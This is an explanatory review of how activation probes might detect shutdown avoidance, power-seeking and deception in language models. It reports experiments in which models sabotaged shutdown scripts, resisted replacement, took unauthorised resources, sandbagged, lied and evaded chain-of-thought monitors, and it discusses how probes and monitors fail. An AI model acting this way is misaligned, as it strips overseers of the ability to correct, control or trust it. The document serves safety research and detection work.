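# Detecting shutdown avoidance and power-seeking from a language model's internal activations, and testing whether probe methods generalise

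## How a probe reads a behaviour from a model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate whether some property is present, such as whether the model is lying or whether a conversation has turned to something dangerous. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers, called its activations. Most probes use the vectors of the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each residual stream vector has 4,096 entries.

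Most probes for misaligned conduct target deception. Developers also want to know when a model acts to keep people from switching it off or replacing it (shutdown avoidance), or gathers more resources or influence than its task needs (power-seeking). Judging whether the methods used for deception also work for these behaviours requires knowing how researchers make a probe and what a good probe score shows.

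Reading a model's text is simpler than probing its activations and is often enough, but harmful conduct can look harmless in a transcript. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text monitor can only infer the model's internal state from its words. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade the company's monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed it to evade them. Probes also need little extra computation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway and only the classifier is added. In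 *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes matched medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation.

### Collecting the transcripts

Training a probe starts with transcripts labelled positive if they show the behaviour and negative if they do not. The probe can use any difference between the two groups to tell them apart, so researchers prefer contrast pairs, which are two inputs that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible.

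Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made their deception pairs from 306 true facts, following a design from the first probes for strategic deception. One transcript in each pair opens with an instruction that the assistant is honest, the other with an instruction that it is deceptive. A user then asks for a fact, and the assistant gives the same true sentence in both transcripts, with the last five words removed so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the words are identical, any difference in their activations must come from the instruction, and the hope is that it reflects an intention to deceive. The probe receives only the activations from the reply, which in one example covers 7 of 56 tokens. The instruction is excluded because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe given its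 activations could score perfectly by detecting that word.

Other concepts need looser pairs. Abdelwahab and colleagues used sentences from a library of free e-books as templates. They had a language model write two new sentences following each template, one that expressed one of their four concepts, such as ambition, and one that did not. A separately prompted classifier then relabelled every sentence, and they kept only the pairs with opposite labels.

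Bajwa and Poesio used off-policy training data, which means that they inserted the replies instead of having the probed model write them. Such data are easy to produce and label, but a model's activations may differ between processing somebody else's lie and producing its own. On-policy text, which the probed model generates itself, is closer to the text a deployed monitor would check. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained their deception probes on inserted facts and tested them on replies that the probed model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, had generated. This compromise is practical because an on-policy training set requires the model to misbehave hundreds of times in ways that somebody can verify.

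Researchers can get round the shortage by using a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it. The term comes from biology, where it means a species kept for study, such as the fruit fly. Researchers then know when the behaviour ought to appear, but a probe that works on the model organism may be detecting traces of the extra training instead of the behaviour.

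### Layers, tokens and weights

Next the researcher runs every transcript through the model and saves the activations at one layer. There is no fixed rule for choosing the layer. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and settled on layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for high-stakes situations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a study of whether models detect that they are being tested, fitted a separate probe at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets, 480 in all, and compared them with random directions and with classifiers given only features such as prompt length. A multi-layer probe uses several layers, either by joining their vectors into one long input or by combining the scores of several one-layer probes. It can detect a property that appears at different layers in different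 texts, but joining the vectors means fitting more weights from the same examples. The choice of layer may matter less than the choice of data. Across 2,000 deception probes, Natarajan and colleagues attributed 70.6% of the variation in performance to the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions and 2.7% to the layer.

A probe has to give one score to a transcript with many token vectors, so it pools them. Mean pooling averages over the tokens, which suits a property that the whole text expresses. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector. It worked best for sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio's tests, where the replies followed a template and differed only near the end. In a long document, averaging can weaken the signal from a short harmful passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to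 detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and keeping the highest token score gave better results.

An attention probe learns the pooling from the data. In its simplest form it has two learned vectors, q and v. For the activation xⱼ of token j,

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ).

Here v·xⱼ, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the token's score, and aⱼ is the token's weight in the average. Attention pooling does not always beat plain averaging. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did consistently worse when one class was much rarer than the other in training, though the two were close in a more standard set-up.

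Then comes the fitting. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the pooled vector x by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the commonest way to find the weights w and a constant b, turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

over the training examples, where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second, which λ controls, keeps the weights small, so that the probe does not contort itself to fit a few odd examples.

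The other common method needs no fitting at all. It takes the mean activation of the positives, μ₊, and the mean activation of the negatives, μ₋, and subtracts:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

A new transcript's score is θ·x, its projection on the line from one class to the other. When the training data are matched pairs, subtracting one class's mean from the other's cancels whatever the two members of each pair share. Neither the mean difference nor logistic regression is best in every test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found the mean difference among the best detectors on *AXBENCH*, a benchmark built on 500 everyday concepts for each test setting. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on unfamiliar data, logistic regression did best for deception and high stakes, and the mean difference did best for sycophancy.

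### Six transcripts in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, and a researcher had three positive and three negative transcripts. The positive activations average (3, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1), so θ = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), and each score is twice the first entry plus the second.

| Transcript | Activation | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | positive | 8 |
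| B | (3, 4) | positive | 10 |
| C | (2, 2) | positive | 6 |
| D | (4, −1) | negative | 7 |
| E | (0, 2) | negative | 2 |
| F | (−1, 2) | negative | 0 |

Researchers usually summarise such a result with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here, the three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. A and B each score higher than all three negatives, which gives six correctly ranked pairs. C scores higher than E and F but lower than D, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

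The direction (1, 1) would have done better. It gives the positives scores of 4, 7 and 4 and the negatives 3, 2 and 1, so all nine pairs are ranked correctly. Logistic regression with a small λ would find a similar direction, because it keeps adjusting the weights while any point lies on the wrong side. But a perfect fit to the training set is weak evidence that the probe has found the behaviour, because with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes, whatever the labels mean.

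To act on a score, a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With a threshold of 7.5, the mean-difference probe catches A and B, misses C and flags no negatives. With a threshold of 5.5, it catches all three positives but also flags D, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts it flags, is one in three. The AUROC is 8/9 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

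Now suppose a second batch of transcripts comes from another source, perhaps with longer prompts, and that this adds (4, 2) to every activation. Every score rises by 10. The order stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the old threshold of 7.5 now flags all six transcripts. For this reason Bajwa and Poesio, who report AUROC, warn that thresholds are not comparable between training data and new data, or between types of probe. The number p from logistic regression has the same problem. It looks like a probability, but McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated. To find the cases a probe was least certain about, they took those nearest the median score rather than those nearest 0.5.

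Developers therefore choose the threshold on a separate validation set. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They then measured errors on test data from different distributions. They also tried using two thresholds, relying on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model led to fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

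A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold where it would be used. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. When the behaviour is rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are true cases.

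### Present, used, transferable

People draw three different conclusions from a good probe score, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim a probe can support is that the activations contain information about the label, or that the label is "decodable". A high score on held-out examples from the same source is strong evidence for this, provided that the probe has not memorised its training data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, which compares the probe's score on the real labels with its score on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. Linear probes tend to show a large gap between the two scores, which is one argument for keeping probes simple. Even then, the information may concern something that merely accompanies the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research,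 gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that picks up how common a word is.

Later layers may not use the information a probe decodes, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm by intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple α of the direction θ to the activations x while the model runs, giving x + αθ, and checks whether the behaviour changes.

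*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared how well probes could decode information with how much that information influenced the model's answers, across training in Pythia, an older family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first saved checkpoint onwards. Steering along the same directions had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and in four of the other five it pushed the answers the wrong way. The paper is a single-author preprint on simple tasks, and it tested one weak kind of edit at one place in the network, so it does not prove that the models did not use the information. It does show that a probe can decode information almost perfectly even when steering along the same direction has no clear effect.

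Whether a direction counts as influencing a model also depends on what one measures. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama towards deception on unfamiliar data, the mean-difference direction shifted Llama's yes-or-no answers about whether a transcript was deceptive, but a second model that graded Llama's free-form replies found little change in how deceptive they were.

In principle, a monitor can detect a behaviour from a by-product that has no causal influence on it, as long as the by-product reliably appears whenever the behaviour does. Nothing guarantees that it will, though. A representation on which the behaviour depends is a more reliable signal, because the model could not easily drop it and still produce the behaviour.

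The remaining claim is transfer, that the probe will work in situations unlike those that produced its training data. A monitor depends on this claim. Natarajan and colleagues compared decoding with transfer directly. When they trained probes on examples from each of ten deception datasets and tested them on other examples from the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard probe trained on the honest and deceptive instruction pairs averaged 0.689 across the same ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell honest replies from deceptive ones, but the direction learned from the instruction pairs was often the wrong one for finding it.

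Probe performance seems to fall further the more the new data differ from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out pairs. The best probe still scored 0.992 on a set that, like the training pairs, varied only the instructions and kept the replies identical. No probe scored above 0.706 on role-played scenarios in which the replies differed. Some of that drop may be due to model size, since their model was small and earlier work with a 70-billion-parameter Llama got much better results on the role-play set.

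Probes can fail to transfer for mundane reasons, such as responding to particular words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when they deleted the word "emergency". A probe for shutdown avoidance could fail in the same way by responding to any mention of servers and off-switches.

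## What counts as shutdown avoidance or power-seeking

Researchers usually score a probe against the same kind of labels they trained it on. If they label every transcript that discusses off-switches as shutdown avoidance, a probe that only detects talk of off-switches will get a perfect AUROC, and they won't be able to tell from the score that the labels are wrong.

Random labelling mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose the two classes are the same size and an annotator flips one label in ten at random. The mean activation of the examples labelled positive becomes 0.9μ₊ + 0.1μ₋, and the mean of those labelled negative becomes 0.9μ₋ + 0.1μ₊. The difference between them is 0.8(μ₊ − μ₋), which is shorter than the original but points the same way, so with enough data the probe ranks transcripts as it did before. Systematic mistakes make the difference point towards something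 else, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

Shutdown avoidance means acting or arguing to stop people from switching off or replacing an AI system, whatever the motive. When that system is the model itself, shutdown avoidance is one form of self-preservation, which also includes protecting the model's current values from retraining. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, influence or options beyond what the assigned task needs.

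Shutdown avoidance and power-seeking are harder to label than false statements. An annotator can check a statement against a reliable source, although showing that the model knew it was false takes more work. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. For power-seeking, there is no reliable source to check. An agent that asks for a bigger server may need it, and the command it types looks the same either way. The label depends on what the task requires and what the operator allows.

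### Topic, preference, action and motive

Labels for shutdown avoidance and power-seeking can record four things. A topic label marks transcripts that mention the subject, such as an explanation of how a kill switch works. A preference label marks transcripts in which the model states a wish, such as to keep running. An action label marks what the model does, such as running a command that disables a shutdown script. A motive label marks both the action and the reason for it, such as disabling the script in order to keep running.

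Datasets often mix a stated desire to avoid shutdown with attempts to prevent it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives an unusually full written label for resisting shutdown in conversation. Pleading, bargaining, stalling, seeking backup copies and recruiting the user as an advocate all count as resistance, but so does simply stating a desire to avoid shutdown. Calm acceptance counts as a negative example. A probe trained on this label could not distinguish a model that dislikes the idea of shutdown from one that tries to prevent it. The label also bans 32 keywords from the positive examples, including "shutdown", "kill switch" and "survival", so a probe can't learn to detect the topic from those words, though it could still learn paraphrases.

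Preference labels are the easiest to collect. In 2023, Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires and found that models trained more on human ratings stated stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It treats KEEP as a self-preservation-like response but warns that the choice doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention.

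An action label is the easiest to verify because it can be based on a log of commands. A log is not enough to label a motive, because different processes can produce the same conduct. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence for claims about human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list several such processes: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, applying a learned habit such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. They ask for different evidence for claims about how a model behaves than for claims about why it behaves that way.

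### Power as average achievable value

The best-known formal account of power leaves motives out. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues model an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R represents a goal, and V\*(s, R) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can collect under that goal. Power is an average over many goals:

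POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The factor in front rescales the total to an amount per step.

Take an agent in state s that must move to an end state and then stay there forever. The reward of each end state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Moving to an end state with reward r yields R(s) + γr + γ²r + ..., which equals R(s) + γr/(1 − γ). Putting this into the definition leaves r, so the agent's power is the average reward of the best end state it can reach. With one reachable end state, that is 1/2. With a free choice of three, the chance that all three rewards fall below x is x³, and the average of the largest is

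∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 3/4.

With n end states it is n/(n + 1), so each additional option adds power, but less than the one before.

Shutdown is an end state too, because the agent can't leave it. If the agent can either accept shutdown or keep running and choose among three other end states, its power is 1/2 if it accepts and 3/4 if it keeps running. Shutdown is the best outcome for only a quarter of goals, because all four rewards have the same distribution. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this: states with more options have more power, keeping options open tends to be optimal, and optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular state that leads only to itself.

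The result depends on the distribution of goals, and a designer who made shutdown rewarding under most goals would reverse it. It also describes agents that act optimally, which language models don't. Turner and colleagues also prove that the tendency has exceptions, because a state with more power is not always favoured by more goals.

The formalism is too broad for labelling. It counts an action as power-seeking if it leads to more power than an alternative would, even when that action is the most direct way to do the assigned job. Installing a software library would often qualify. A label must therefore also require that the gain in power exceeds what the task needs. Power would also be hard to calculate for a real transcript, because a researcher would have to list every outcome open to a software agent and choose a distribution of goals over them.

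The theory explains why researchers often study the two behaviours together. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, note that under nearly every definition a power-seeking system will avoid shutdown, since a system that can't act has no power. But a system that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily power-seeking. A game-playing agent that avoids ending the game to score more points is harmless, and an agent that stalls for a minute to save its work gains very little. An individual transcript can also show power-seeking without shutdown avoidance, because an agent can collect permissions for weeks without anybody trying to switch it off.

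Formal definitions of shutdown can also miss some ways of avoiding it. Gunter and colleagues represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave. A modeller can add conditions, such as requiring the agent to leave no copies of itself or helpers running elsewhere. An agent could still "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. Their definition also allows an agent to resist for a while if it eventually shuts down. Carey and Everitt's stricter standard, "shutdown instructability", requires the agent to shut down whenever asked, to make sure people ask when its continued running would be harmful, and to do no harm by stopping.

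Current tests rarely cover the requirement that people be able to request a shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) applies its method to seven models on three sets of software engineering tasks and checks whether agents comply once a shutdown request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant.

### The shutdown-script experiments

The most disputed evidence on shutdown avoidance comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In its 2025 experiments, a model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to continue, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Other models sabotaged it less often.

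In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the set-up. They suspected that the model had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without being told which took priority. They ran 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
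| Shutdown notice during the task | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is complete | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Submitting answers early, saving results or reading the shutdown script all counted as non-compliance, so the 93% of runs in which Gemini did not comply were not necessarily sabotage. Some of the failures in the warned condition were more serious, because Gemini tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run. In its written reasoning in the failed runs, Gemini referred to finishing the task or not losing its progress. When shutdown was given priority, o3 and OpenAI's smaller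 o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Clearer instructions did not always eliminate shutdown avoidance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that in Palisade's follow-up tests, xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time when told to allow it even if that meant not completing the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over literally any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment and found it less effective than their own. In February 2026 Palisade described a robot version in which explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the effect, but the cause of the rest is unknown.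 *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that their explanation missed the worrying part: a model that reasons "shutdown would stop me finishing, so I should prevent it" has found a strategy that serves almost any goal, and obeying a clear order to allow shutdown doesn't show that it lacks this reasoning. One of the two replied by distinguishing a narrow form of shutdown avoidance, in which the model protects its current task, from a general form, in which training has made it protect itself whenever it can. The experiments fit the narrow form, and although they don't rule out the general one, they give little reason to believe in it.

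The dispute affects what a probe's positive training examples contain. Positives from the original set-up would mostly show a model given conflicting instructions, so a probe trained to separate them from ordinary transcripts might learn to detect that conflict. Positives from runs where shutdown clearly had priority would avoid this problem, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini produced no positives in those runs.

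### The same upgrade decision from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation as resisting shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned objective, which is narrower than the definition above. The paper looks for inconsistency instead of asking a model whether it wants to survive, because training can teach a model to deny it.

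Migliarini and colleagues' benchmark gives a model the same upgrade decision twice, once as the deployed system that faces replacement and once as the candidate that would take over. Both versions show the same results for the two systems on three to five standard tests, with the candidate ahead by up to five percentage points on average. The model shows self-preservation if it recommends keeping the old system when it is deployed and installing the new one when it is the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios with this reversal. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would make the opposite reversal equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite reversal extremely rare.

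Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast had the highest, 77.7%. Reversals were most common when the candidate was only slightly better. In those cases, models in the deployed role cited switching costs and operational risks that the prompt had not mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when they were in the candidate role. More reasoning lowered the rate. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at low reasoning effort to 37.9% at high effort.

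A model may also reverse its answer because it argues for whichever side it is given. To test for this, Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral version in which the model compares two systems, neither of which is itself. The answers models gave as the candidate generally matched their neutral answers, but in the most biased models, the answers given as the deployed system matched them poorly. This suggests that resistance to replacement causes most of the inconsistency. The pattern for gpt-oss-20b is less clear. At small performance gaps, its neutral answers mostly agreed with those it gave as the deployed system, and as the candidate it argued for upgrades that it declined in the neutral version.

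A low rate can also be misleading. When the researchers used real test results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including those with lower published scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. It was consistent, but perhaps because it deferred to almost every rival.

Models' decisions about their own shutdown also change with context. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make such decisions with and without information about peer models. The information raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Some models also protected other models from shutdown, which counts as shutdown avoidance but not as self-preservation. A dataset should therefore record which system faced shutdown.

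The role-swap design yields preference labels, because the model makes a recommendation but takes no action. Each label also applies to a pair of answers, while a probe reads one transcript at a time, and "keep the current system" is a reasonable answer on its own. To label single transcripts, a researcher would have to mark the deployed model's answer positive only when both the candidate and the neutral version chose the upgrade.

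### Shortcuts in simulated workplaces

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured actions. It placed agents in seven small simulated workplaces, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, but can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it must finish its analyses before its virtual machine closes, but can tamper with the shutdown controls. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut. A program checks the resulting files and services to determine whether the agent took it, so the label doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

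Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, making 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and 73 of those were on three tasks. Eighty-six cases are too few to train most probes on. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of them, and outsiders can't read Gemini's activations. The other eight models took the shortcut only 29 times.

In the baseline, which forbade the shortcut but left the official route open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37. Describing success as critical made no difference, and adding an existential threat made almost none. In two further variants, the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't. The agents seem to have used shortcuts mainly to finish their work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues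 also read the transcripts and found that the shortcut was directed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first.

These labels need sorting before anyone uses them as labels for power-seeking. Of the 86 positives counted above, 18 come from variants that permitted the shortcut. In others, the model broke the rules but took no more than the task needed. For example, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short with the official route blocked, and it moved exactly 500 from another team. The transfer was unauthorised, but it doesn't meet the definition of power-seeking, which requires a gain beyond the task's needs. Moving 5,000 would have met the definition.

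### What the tests leave undecided

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full range, and whether its findings would hold in real deployments. No study had high validity for real deployments. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The weaknesses in the evidence lie mostly in the tests, so the grade does not show that models lack the property. The evidence covers models available up to mid-2025, so we can infer little from it about newer ones.

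The doubts about what a test measures largely match those that Smith and colleagues raise about deception.

One question is whether the conduct is strategic or a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without considering what they believe. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise be responding to a learned trigger. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector might catch one kind and miss the other, because the two may have little in common inside the model. A coding agent may also disable a shutdown script by reflex, because training taught it to remove whatever blocks a task. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the conduct changes with it, as in the variants tested in *Instrumental Choices*.

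Role-play is another difficulty. Smith and colleagues describe a deception test that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Shutdown tests have the same weakness. In 33% of Gemini's failures to comply in the unwarned version of the maths experiment, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% for the smaller number of failures after a warning. A model may treat disabling a script as a move in a puzzle, in which case its action is labelled correctly but its motive isn't.

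Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues considered its claim to be Qwen honest. This matters less for the behaviours here, because an agent can take unneeded permissions whatever it believes about its identity. But beliefs do affect motive, since a model that doesn't believe a shutdown notice has no reason to protect itself from the shutdown.

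Shutdown avoidance and power-seeking are in one respect easier to label than deception, because they often consist of actions that contradict what an agent says. Smith and colleagues suggest that such actions would be the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. A chat model without tools can contradict itself only in text, which gives no clue as to which statement it believes.

Smith and colleagues' assessments of possible workarounds also mostly apply here. Deception researchers can try to detect the broader category of knowing falsehood, and the equivalent for shutdown avoidance and power-seeking is to label actions without labelling motives. Researchers can take labels from the chain of thought when it contains the model's plan, but every positive example then includes an explicit statement of intent, and a probe may detect only such statements. They can train a model organism to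 resist shutdown, but that may instil a reflex. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic ones, but they object that nobody can confirm this without strategic cases to test on.

### A labelling rule for each behaviour

These difficulties favour labelling actions and recording the motive separately, where there is evidence for it. A transcript is positive for shutdown avoidance if it meets three conditions:

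- Earlier in the transcript, the model learned that somebody might switch off or replace an AI system, whether itself or another.
- It then did or said something that would prevent, delay or reverse this if it worked. Persuading an operator not to send the request counts, but stating a preference doesn't.
- Its instructions clearly gave shutdown priority or ruled out that kind of interference. Using an approved tool to request more time doesn't count.

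The negative examples should come from the same situations, but with the model complying. Transcripts with ambiguous instructions belong in a separate group, because labelling them positive or negative would train the probe partly on ambiguity.

To label power-seeking, the researcher lists what the task needs, including accounts, permissions, money and computing time, before seeing what the model does. A transcript is positive if the model gains or keeps something useful that is not on the list and could have finished the task without it. The researcher records separately whether the operator allowed the gain. The negatives should include transcripts in which the model acquires a lot because its task requires a lot. Otherwise a probe can succeed by detecting any acquisition.

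The table applies both rules to some real and some invented cases.

| Conduct | Shutdown avoidance | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how a kill switch works | no | no |
| Says, when asked, that it would rather not be replaced | no (preference only) | no |
| Urges a user to campaign against its planned retirement, against instructions | yes | no |
| Renames a shutdown script to finish its maths problems, though shutdown had priority | yes | no |
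| Moves the 500 credits it needs from another team without approval | no | no (unauthorised) |
| Creates an administrator account that its task doesn't require | no | yes |
| Copies itself to an outside server to escape replacement | yes | yes |

Attributing a motive to a model requires running the same scenario repeatedly with one thing changed each time. Resistance to shutdown suggests self-preservation if the model still resists when the task is finished and the instructions are clear, but resists less when the shutdown notice concerns an unrelated system. Taking extra resources suggests a wish for power if the model still takes them when they don't help with the task. Few transcripts would meet these conditions. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked Gemini to shut down after it had finished its maths problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

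## What deception probes detect and where they fail to transfer

Researchers have many more labelled examples of deception than of shutdown avoidance or power-seeking, and they have tried similar probes on many deception datasets. Deception is therefore the best behaviour for testing whether a probe trained in one situation works in another. If a method trained on one kind of lie doesn't work on other kinds, there is little reason to expect it to work on resisting shutdown.

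### The original instruction-pair probe

Most later work starts from the probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on pairs in which the same true statement follows an honest instruction and a dishonest one, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later copied. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement, which turned "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" into something like "The blue whale is the", so the probe couldn't learn to recognise true or false claims. The probe is a logistic regression, with λ set to 10, fitted to the activations of the remaining tokens at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. To score a new reply, they averaged the scores of its tokens. They also tried a second training set of replies to simple role-play scenarios.

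Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on scenarios very different from statements about whales. In one, Llama plays a stock trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to admit it in a report. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

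The 1% false positive rate in that result was measured on chat unrelated to deception. It doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest replies in situations that invite a lie, or show whether the same threshold works for other kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models generated. In one of its datasets, Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier checks had confirmed that it knew. An instruction-pair probe at layer 40 ranked these replies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat. A second detector, built from characters who deny what they know, caught 88% of the lies at that threshold but also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

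### What the probe responds to

Natarajan and colleagues, who built on the original probe, note that averaging over tokens sometimes produced the wrong verdict and that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. In follow-up work, Parrack and colleagues found that it often flagged fiction and harmless role-play, so the probe may partly be distinguishing reciting facts from making things up.

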